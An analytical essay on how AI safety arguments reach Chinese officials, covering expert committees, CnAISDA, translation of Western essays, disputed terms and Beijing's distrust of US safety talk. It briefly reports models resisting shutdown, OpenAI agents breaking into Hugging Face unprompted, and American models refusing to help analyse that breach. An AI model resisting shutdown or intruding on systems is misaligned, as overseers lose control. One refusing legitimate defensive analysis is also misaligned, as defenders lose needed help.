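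Xi's speech of July 2026 goes further by tying human control to laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In the almost five years since the *Norms*, ChatGPT had appeared, Chinese models had come close to the frontier, and developers had reported models that resisted shutdown. The committee may have supplied the words that leaders used when these things happened, but there is no way to separate its influence from that of the events.

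Leaders can also borrow an expert's phrase and change its meaning. In 2024 Xue Lan led the drafting of a report that called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits when someone reduces the risks. The following April, Xi told the Politburo that AI could be an "international public good". A ChinaTalk writer thinks Xi may have got the expression from Xue, but notes that Xi was talking about sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries, rather than about safety.

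### From deepfakes to "deep synthesis"

China's rules on AI-generated media began with a fear of deepfakes (深度伪造), which are realistic fake images and recordings, but they regulate "deep synthesis" (深度合成), a broader and more positive term.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | A user puts one actress's face on another in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video goes viral |
| Early 2019 | The CAC asks the industry alliance to form a committee on AI and online content |
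| April 2019 | Legislators announce a civil-code amendment against faking a person's likeness, after "some ministries" raise the problem |
| November 2019 | Two months after an uproar over the face-swapping app Zao, the CAC and two other agencies require labels on fake video and audio |
| May 2020 | Tencent's research institute proposes the term "deep synthesis" |
| December 2020 | The Central Committee includes deepfakes in a list of problems that need regulation |
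| January 2022 | The CAC publishes draft rules on "deep synthesis" |
| November 2022 | The CAC and two ministries sign the final rules |

Officials were already determined to regulate deepfakes when Tencent published its report, so the company's arguments did not cause the rules. Scholars did not cause them either, but did help officials understand the problem. CAICT, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the new committee, which collected examples of software for making and detecting fakes. Much of the early thinking came from abroad. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, including a video by the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works.

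Tencent, which owns streaming platforms, a film studio and some very successful games, had a lot to gain from AI-generated media. In a report, its researchers called the word "deepfake" unscientific and said it gave the whole technology a bad name. They described uses in education and health care and asked governments not to rush. State media had until then never used the report's preferred term, "deep synthesis", but twenty months later the CAC used it in the title of its draft rules.

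Sheehan says it remains a mystery how the term got there. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for it, or regulators may have picked it up because others had begun to use it. Officials had been thinking mainly about swapped faces, but the report drew attention to many other kinds of generated content, and the rules also cover text and image enhancement. The CAC may have planned wide rules all along, but if the report did influence the scope, it brought more of Tencent's own business under regulation than the company wanted.

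How deepfakes and recommendation algorithms reached the Central Committee is more relevant to warnings about catastrophe. Sheehan credits the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the main regulator for both before the Central Committee put them on its list. The CAC had good reason to do so, since new rules would increase its power. Scientists who worry about loss of control might get further with the leadership if an ambitious agency saw the issue as a way to expand. The CAC's yearly updates of its risk framework suggest that it may be starting to see it that way.

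Even though officials wanted the deepfake rules, almost four years passed between the founding of the committee and January 2023, when the rules took effect. The alliance set up a similar committee on AI safety and security in September 2023, under the same director, Shi Lin of CAICT. At the same pace, its work would lead to binding rules in the second half of 2027. This is a very rough estimate, because viral scandals added pressure for the deepfake rules, which threatened no one's plans for frontier AI.

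### How CnAISDA came about

CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, is the experts' clearest success. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account, drawing on dozens of interviews. The main figures were Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a security think-tank at Tsinghua University.

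Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s but had no institution to work on them. That changed after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists said they would like a Chinese institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then bid to host it, and some put up websites claiming to represent it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that same month. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations bearing almost the same name that the association later took. The association officially launched in Paris in February 2025, at a side event of an international AI summit.

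It is still unclear which ministries backed the association. Fu wrote only that it had "government support." Singer and colleagues think it possible that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, approved it. MIIT is connected to the association through two of its research bodies, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The second has done little work on AI safety, and may be there for administrative support or to speak for industry in a group full of people who worry about risk.

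A network was the easiest way to settle the competition, because the government did not have to choose between Beijing and Shanghai or between one ministry's institute and another's, and each member kept its own work and staff. Canada, France and India had already spread the job across several organisations. But this arrangement left the centre weak. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had staff, research teams or a budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff.

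Officials probably approved the association mainly because they wanted a place in international discussions. Experts had been making their arguments about risk for years, but in 2023 other countries set up institutes and China had none. The association's name fits this explanation, since "safety" comes before "development" in the English version but after it in the Chinese.

The experts seem to have influenced what the association stands for. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that AI might become hard to control. Chinese officials could have done the same if they had only wanted to take part in international discussions. Instead, in the document it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reprint in part, CnAISDA called for agreed thresholds to give early warning of AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence.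 The Chinese version is a little weaker, with early warnings but no thresholds. Both versions say that the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. Fu did not go that far when she introduced the association in a newspaper article, and she defended open-source models on the grounds that their openness makes problems easier to find.

CnAISDA's supporters may have influenced Xi himself. Two months after the association's launch in Paris, he told the Politburo that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and called for warning systems, a call officials have repeated ever since. Singer and colleagues see a possible link to the association, as does the ChinaTalk writer, who points out how similar the language is. But the Party had used much the same language before the association existed. In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and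 control" against biological dangers. Xi's staff could have taken the wording from there, since the Chinese government normally talks about disasters this way. Perhaps the experts persuaded the leadership that AI belongs on the list of possible disasters, but the wording alone can't show that.

CnAISDA's best-documented activity since then came at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where companies restated their safety commitments under its name. Member organisations such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have done much more, but some were testing models before the association existed. Singer and colleagues had named the conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. Li Qiang spoke there about security risks in general terms, and the companies' new commitments were still voluntary.

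## Does language keep safety arguments out of Beijing?

Much of the writing on existential risk first appeared in English, while China's leaders and officials work in Chinese. If language were the main reason the arguments have had so little effect on binding rules, good translators could fix much of the problem cheaply. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, names Babel Translation among several recent efforts to spread AI safety writing in China and describes them as groundwork for an international pause.

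But Chinese scientists have had access to the main ideas for years. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and the then chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI endorsed the Chinese translation of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI under human control. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, on existential risks of all kinds, is also available in Chinese.

### Who reads the Western essays

The most detailed measurements are in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026). Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group. All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years.

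| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | America should keep its lead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States can deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | America and China race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over a million |
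| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Dario Amodei) | Powerful AI brings grave risks that people can defend against | More than 20 | Over a million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff rates the WeChat accounts AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) highest for quality, and each has millions of followers. Threads about Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views. The English originals also appear to be freely accessible in mainland China.

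About 52 of the 61 sources, or 85 percent, were neutral, taking no position on the essay's claims. AI Era even called Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "gentle and elegant", although he is a leading advocate of restricting chip sales to China. Duff describes the overall pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". That is a stronger claim than his numbers support, because an editor who thinks a prediction of doom is absurd can still summarise it neutrally to attract readers.

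State media took little part. The only state responses Duff found were coverage of "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay in The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state outlet, and a state-backed think-tank's discussion of "Superintelligence Strategy". But official outlets do carry such warnings when they are news. On 10 September 2026, Guangming Online republished a Global Times report, translated on David Cowhig's blog, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. It appeared two days after the original Axios story, and its headline mentioned the destruction of humanity. State editors evidently don't treat the idea as forbidden, at least when Americans express it.

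Duff measured online coverage, so his figures can't show what officials read or believe. View counts may include the same person more than once, and a collection of articles about an essay leaves out everyone who ignored it. The leaders' reading is private, and Xi's staff may have summarised all four essays for him or none of them.

Duff suggests that the essays could reach regulators through the academics and journalists who follow foreign debates and help make Chinese rules. Foreign debate about deepfakes reached regulators this way, although Chinese officials already had their own reasons to worry about deepfakes.

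### What Chinese editors leave out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43 percent of Duff's sources mentioned it. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One likely reason for the difference is that the plot of "AI 2027" depends on this competition, whereas an editor can cut Amodei's remarks about China and leave most of his argument intact.

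Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that left out all the events involving China.

Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts without instructions from the state, because some sources discussed the passages on China openly. Editors may also have decided that their readers cared more about the technology than about geopolitics.

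A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, shows self-censorship more directly. He wrote in September 2026 that advanced AI might lead either to communism or to a world in which a few companies control most resources. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he stopped after a few words about communism, explaining that he was worried about the censors. He wrote much more freely about AI itself, complaining that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race".

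In all these cases the writers cut the politics and kept the warnings about AI. So censorship doesn't seem to stop Chinese readers from learning about catastrophic risk, but it can mislead them about the people giving the warnings. A Chinese reader of the Wall Street News version won't learn from it that Amodei counts the Chinese government among the dangers, and may trust him more than a reader of the original would.

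### Words that shift in translation

Chinese has established words for all the main ideas, but they don't always mean quite the same as the English ones.

| Chinese | Usual English | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (anquan) | Safety; security | One word covers a rogue model, a hacked model and a banned opinion |
| 失控 | Loss of control | People also say it of a skidding car, and it leaves open who lost control |
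| 对齐 | Alignment | Literally "to line up", without saying whose values the model should match |
| 通用人工智能 | Artificial general intelligence | 通用 also means "general-purpose", so an official may only want a versatile tool |
| 生存风险 | Existential risk | Literally "survival risk", which suggests extinction but not a permanent loss of humanity's prospects |

The standards committee TC260 published security requirements for generative AI in 2024, and Wasil and Durgin translate parts of them. Providers must suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row. They must also treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. Both instructions concern anquan. An English reader who saw only the first would think the document was about censorship. The second, read alone, might suggest that China had begun to regulate loss of control, but "treat with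 caution" does not oblige anyone to run a test.

The meaning of the AI clause in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 can depend heavily on the translator. The Chinese is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which means, word by word, "establish / artificial intelligence / safety or security / supervision and regulation / system".

The Party's official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Zhang and Li, two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, use "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" in the English title of their paper on the subject.

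The official English translation could describe several agencies monitoring AI to make sure it does no harm. An American who read it that way might look for a Chinese institute that could compare results from tests of dangerous models. The version with "security" sounds more like a single binding regime against hacking, leaks and hostile content, which would make the internet regulator and the police the natural counterparts. The Chinese grammar can't settle which reading is right, because 制度 can be singular or plural and the clause doesn't show whether the system protects people from AI or AI from attackers.

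A translator has to pick "safety" or "security", so English readers may think the Party made a decision it had left open. Chinese officials can read the same ambiguous clause without choosing, and each agency can cite it to support its own plans.

The choice of word matters less when a problem is described specifically. In September 2026 researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, showed how AI tools could help them create a bug that took over a WeChat account in seconds. Thorbecke reports that Tencent's engineers responded quickly and fixed it. They did not first have to decide whether it was a problem of AI safety or AI security.

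The Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an article on 16 November 2026 about 智能爆发, another disputed phrase. jacquesthibs translates it as "intelligence explosion", but notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could just mean fast progress. But the article says AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, which is a serious warning on either reading.

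### What English readers miss

English readers misunderstand Chinese debates too. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that intelligent people in the AI industry often tell him they aren't China experts, then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. He adds that several AI experts long insisted that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not take AGI seriously. By January 2026, the founders of leading Chinese AI companies were openly discussing their hopes for AGI in Chinese at a summit in Beijing.

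Most English readers rely on a few newsletters, think-tanks and bloggers to choose what to translate. The newsletter Sinification translated an essay in which the political economist Di compares America's pursuit of AI to a quest for divine enlightenment and calls China's approach pragmatic. MIRI's memo collects Chinese warnings about loss of control and extinction. Reading only one of these would give a very different idea of Chinese opinion from reading only the other.

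Search terms create a similar bias. Chinese authors who use "existential risk" (生存风险) and "alignment" (对齐), two of the terms Wasil and Durgin searched for, have often read the international literature on AI safety, so they are more likely than their colleagues to agree with it. The search could also miss officials who describe the same danger in different words, such as the phrase about "human survival and development" (人类生存发展) in the 2026 safety framework. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations of statements when they were available, and so inherited earlier translators' choices.

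In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds a related problem in how Americans view China's technical progress. Because they are anxious about losing a race, Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as representative. People who want cooperation can make the same mistake by treating one speech by Xi as proof that Beijing has changed its mind.

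ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that two opposite claims circulating in English both overlook the bigger obstacle to AI safety work in China, which is a lack of money. One claim is that Chinese people are natural techno-optimists who don't worry much about AI. The other is that China has been converted to the cause of safety, which resurfaces once or twice a year when Xi or another senior figure gives a suitable speech. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, but charities must register and accept government supervision, and independent AI safety groups have almost no funding. People who care about the subject usually have to earn a living from something else. The small number of Chinese essays on extinction may therefore reflect scarce funding more than what Chinese researchers believe.

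### "Super intelligence" or "artificial intelligence"?

On 22 September 2026, in the week of Xi's visit to Washington, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. After their talks, he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

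Beijing's reply was polite and noncommittal. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China "respects the US side's wording", in a statement that used "artificial intelligence". The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's reaction. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the two sides could "seek consensus" as the technology develops, which implies that they had not reached one. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, drawing on the Associated Press, reports that Xi's interpreters kept using the Chinese for "artificial intelligence".

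The difference affects the channel that the two governments set up at the summit for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls it a channel for "SI incidents", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Researchers had used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that don't yet exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. No incident could qualify yet if "SI" had that meaning, but an ordinary chatbot failure could count in Trump's usage.

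Beijing may have had a political reason to keep its own term. Chinese scholars call Bostrom's hypothetical machine 超级智能, which is also the most literal translation of Trump's phrase. Using that term might make China seem to accept that superintelligence already exists and belongs to America. Trump came close to claiming this at a summit in Shenzhen in November, when he said that Americans had "just invented SI", according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. Each government seems to have understood the other's term and to have had its own reasons for the one it used.

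Liu Chong directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think-tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. He has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms and standards for AI risk that governments, companies and researchers could all understand, according to a 30 September report by the South Korean news agency Newspim, which cited the South China Morning Post.

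Liu gave some examples of what the two sides should settle:

- how independently an AI system can act before its autonomy becomes dangerous
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- when rising risk should lead developers to slow or stop training

The last is surprising from an institute tied to China's security service, because an agreed answer could restrain Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. But instead of fixed red lines, Liu prefers a flexible system whose responses change with the risk. He also says neither country would need to share its core technology or model parameters.

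A bilingual glossary would solve only part of this problem. The two governments could quickly agree on a translation of "dangerous autonomy" and still disagree about where it begins, since a strict threshold might apply to one country's best model and not the other's. Liu's proposal also partly serves Chinese interests, because he wants American companies, most of whose leading models are closed, to take the lead in disclosing risks. Still, clearer terms would make it harder for either side to sign a vague promise and later claim to have meant something else.

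### Vocabulary, censorship and disagreement

If language were the main obstacle, Chinese people who read English well should be more worried about AI than those who don't. Some are, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who co-wrote an English-language warning about extinction. But students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, most of whom have studied English since childhood, mostly rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity with extinction. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese AI workers in close contact with their American counterparts are starting to suspect them of anti-Chinese ideology. Contact with foreigners can affect opinions in several ways, so these cases can't isolate the effect of language, but they don't suggest that it is large.

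The disagreement about timing probably matters more than language. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that American companies fear AI will soon improve itself so quickly that people lose control. Chinese companies have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, so they expect this to be a long way off, and policymakers seem to agree. An official who shares that view could fully understand Amodei's essay and still prefer to spend money on spreading AI through the economy.

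People also disagree about what the state could do if an AI system went wrong. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing's imagined response is to pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible. That might work against a system running in one Chinese data centre, but not against copies abroad. But this objection would be just as easy to make in Chinese.

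Vocabulary is therefore the smallest part of the barrier and the easiest to fix. It causes more trouble for foreigners interpreting Chinese documents, and for diplomats writing joint ones, than for Chinese readers of safety arguments. Censorship mainly removes criticism of China. Most of the remaining barrier is disagreement about how soon the danger will come and how well the state could handle it, along with distrust of the Americans who warn about it.

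The *Qiushi* article supports this division. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls its language on existential risk the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet. The argument that AI could threaten human survival had by then appeared in Chinese in a journal that Party officials are expected to read, but the article did not call for slowing down.

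## What makes officials accept or distrust a safety argument?

A Chinese official who reads a safety argument in clear Chinese will still consider what China would lose by acting on it and who is making the argument. The evidence comes from articles, editorials and press conferences. These show which arguments officials repeat or attack in public, but not what they privately believe.

### Development as a form of security

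Any argument for restraint conflicts with the Party maxim that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Sheehan judged in 2024 that China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about safety.

Under the maxim, delaying AI is also dangerous, because it leaves China weaker than its rivals. Officials therefore can't defend a delay simply as the cautious choice, as a regulator can when holding back a doubtful drug. An adviser who wants to slow the laboratories has to show that their models are more dangerous than falling behind, and officials can already see what falling behind looks like.

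Even the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, puts development first. His article of 13 September 2026, in David Cowhig's translation, lists eight points from Xi Jinping's statements on AI. The first is that AI is a strategic industry, and the second is that innovation should be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". A baseline is a minimum, so a laboratory that meets it can go as fast as it likes. CAICT, the industry ministry's think-tank, also treated security as part of development rather than a reason to slow it when it wrote in January 2026 that a "security core" (安全内核) must sit inside the "development flywheel" (发展飞轮).

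Because China is behind the United States in AI, it has a reason to oppose a freeze on training but could have a reason to accept a ceiling on capability. Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead. If both countries stopped all training for a year, the gap would be the same when they started again, and China would have lost a year in which it might have caught up. If they agreed instead never to exceed a certain level of capability, the Americans would reach that level first and have to wait there while the Chinese closed the gap.

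Xi seems to see the competition as a matter of catching up. At the White House on 24 September he said it should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with one winner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*. Donald Trump had written before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Trump had an obvious interest in claiming that Xi agreed with him, but in his public remarks that day Xi talked about human control and did not ask for limits on what models can do.

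Work on safety has grown under the doctrine alongside the effort to catch up, as Sheehan expected. Yao Xu (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes the national objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against "the risks of unchecked development". Beijing has accepted commercial losses to protect children from AI companions. Because the maxim justifies development as a means to security, an official who thought a particular system endangered the state could use the same reasoning to stop it. No official is publicly known to have done so with a Chinese frontier model.

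### Warnings that come with chip controls

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. They found plenty of support for this view in an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026. Amodei argued that the industry had to slow down, which would eventually require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

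These requests are consistent from an American point of view. A company with a long lead can slow down without being overtaken, so keeping chips from China makes it easier for Anthropic to be cautious. A Chinese reader, however, sees a rival asking for a bigger lead first and offering to negotiate later.

The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid under the People's Daily, made this point in an editorial the next day. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of wanting to strangle China's progress before talking to Beijing, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). The editorial listed three hostile measures:

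- the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines
- the crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one
- better protection of American model weights against theft

The last item makes it hard to separate safety from rivalry. Guarding a dangerous model against theft is a basic precaution, since terrorists could steal it, but American companies presumably worry most about theft by China.

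Yet the editorial did not reject the danger itself. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026) quotes the editorial's warning that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". The editors used the central idea of the safety argument to argue against chip controls.

The Foreign Ministry's replies that week allow a rough comparison. On 14 September, a journalist asked spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Amodei's essay. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. The next day, when journalists asked about the researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone, he called for stronger safeguards against AI getting out of control.

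The researchers' claim was more frightening than Amodei's, and they had ties to the same company, but the ministry called only Amodei's essay "fearmongering". The most likely reason is that he had described China as a danger and asked for measures against it. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei runs a large company and the ministry may have prepared its second answer with the coming summit in mind. Still, the two answers suggest that officials object less to a warning of catastrophe than to the policies that come with it.

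One often-quoted reply may not have been about Amodei's essay. Stan writes that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. But Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry said almost the same thing about American accusations of distillation on 9 September, before Amodei published the essay. Either the ministry repeated itself or the press reported the earlier remark as a response to the essay.

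Three researchers interviewed by the Global Times made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people believe AI will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". By his reasoning, Anthropic gains power as Washington takes its warnings more seriously.

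The suspicion is older than Amodei's essay and rests partly on US government actions. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi's complaint about "a complete blockade on China's chips". Around the same time, a research team at the state-security think-tank CICIR wrote about a new era of "AI containment" against China.

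In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic had no practical way to check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the order to Cold War tactics. Science and Technology Daily (2026), the science ministry's newspaper, described such restrictions as an attempt to preserve American supremacy and widen the technology gap. An American official might see a limit on who can use a dangerous model as a safety measure, but it denies the technology to everyone in China.

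Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by The Korea Times, thinks the obvious question for Beijing to ask Washington is what cooperation on frontier AI safety would consist of if America wants to cooperate while restricting China's access to computing power.

Some of the distrust comes from misreading Americans' motives. In ChinaTalk, Irene Zhang writes that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and polls to explain what American technology leaders do, and look for evidence of a coordinated plot against China. She says they often miss how sincerely the Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei prefers democracy, thinks AI will bring enormous power, and so wants democracies to have it first. He was baffled that this was the whole explanation.

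Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral that month, accepts the premise of safety warnings but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects AI to match his own specialist programming within a year. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, so he is staying at DeepSeek to help build a rival. Convincing someone like him that AI will be immensely powerful gives him another reason to race, unless he also trusts the other side.

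There is good evidence that the suspicion does not rule out cooperation. Liu Chong of CICIR wants China and the United States to agree on when to slow or stop training, although his institute had complained of containment the year before. Trump's behaviour also fits badly with the theory that slowing AI is a coordinated plot to contain China. He called the effort a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America.

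### The Party's fear of losing political control

An AI system that nobody could stop would also be outside the Party's control, so an argument about loss of control should appeal to officials whose first concern is the Party's power. That concern is official doctrine, and the State Council's May 2025 white paper on national security has a section headed "insist on putting political security first" (坚持把政治安全摆在首位).

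Chen's article shows how this priority shapes a list of AI risks. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first of Chen's six risks is a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", from "hostile forces" who use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. The other five are more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and military uses of AI.

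In most of these cases people cause the harm, and the AI only does what they want. A perfectly obedient model could flood Chinese social media with rumours. The natural remedies, such as censorship and tracing fake accounts, would do little about a model that deceives its developers. Chen's worry about algorithms in social governance comes closest to loss of control, since officials may gradually leave their decisions to software. But his six risks do not include an AI that escapes and acts on its own goals.

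This omission is strong evidence against assuming that the Party's interest in control will make it fear rogue AI. Chen runs the ministry that protects the Party from its enemies, so if that interest naturally led to such a fear, his list would be one of the first places to find it. AI also gives the Party new ways to control society. The government's "AI+" plan, as Cowhig summarises it, includes city management, public safety and law enforcement. An official in those fields may well see a more capable model as a gain for political security.

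The motive could still help indirectly. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly. Officials might build such a system to stop rumours and hackers, and later add tests for self-replication. Adding those tests would depend on whether the regulators running the system thought the danger was real.

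### A strategy built on useful applications

The "AI+" plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. More than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig. An official whose job is to get AI into factories and hospitals will mostly hear about wrong diagnoses, leaked data and lost jobs. Warnings about superintelligence are about something the plan doesn't mention.

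Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes China's focus on cheap, nearly state-of-the-art open-weight models largely to American export controls. China has fewer advanced chips, so it competes in areas that require fewer of them. This strategy fits the belief, expressed by several senior Chinese scientists, that AGI is far off, but it's hard to know which came first. Officials may find it convenient to believe that AGI is distant because China could not easily get enough chips for a race to build it. If so, a larger supply of chips might change their beliefs about AGI more than another expert report would.

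Some advisers think about AI mostly as a contest for customers. Di, the Renmin University economist who often meets officials, advises a "land-grabbing" approach, in which China wins the AI markets of countries between the two powers at the lowest possible cost, and at a loss if necessary. Safety tests that delayed Chinese models or raised their price would hinder this plan.

But such a strategy could also make limits on frontier models easier to accept. If most of the value comes from using existing models, China would lose relatively little by not training the most dangerous ones, and less than America's leading laboratories, whose business depends on being ahead. Chinese officials don't appear to have made this argument in public, perhaps because they don't want to give up competing at the frontier.

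The line between applying AI and building AGI is also less clear than the strategy implies. "AI+" calls for automated research and engineering, and a system that could do AI research would be a step towards the self-improvement that safety researchers fear. The 2026 safety framework already reports signs of self-improvement, and a *Qiushi* article in November took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Of officials' reasons for discounting safety arguments, the belief that AGI is distant is probably the easiest for events to overturn.

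### Mythos, Hugging Face and Kimi K3

Three events in 2026 gave officials more concrete evidence than any essay had. The first was the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos. In his article, Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber power. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), he wrote that they marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and write malware. He saw a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure but did not claim that anyone had used either model against it.

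Martin notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a similar warning in June. Chen's answer to Mythos was essentially defensive, and he left out China's own offensive hacking. He described a new phase of "AI versus AI", and anyone who sees cybersecurity that way will want China to have better AI as soon as possible. On this evidence, the fear of Mythos supported the development-first doctrine.

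The July attack on Hugging Face was closer to what safety researchers had predicted, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company without anyone telling them to. Leading American models then refused to analyse the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model.

Chinese state media first presented the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident as a success for Chinese technology. The Global Times report *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 23 July 2026) quoted experts who said that "blocking technology and building barriers" could not solve global AI risks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that state media increasingly presented open source as a response to an American "AI Iron Curtain". Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging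 Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, saw the incident as a sign of how much the two countries' AI industries depend on each other.

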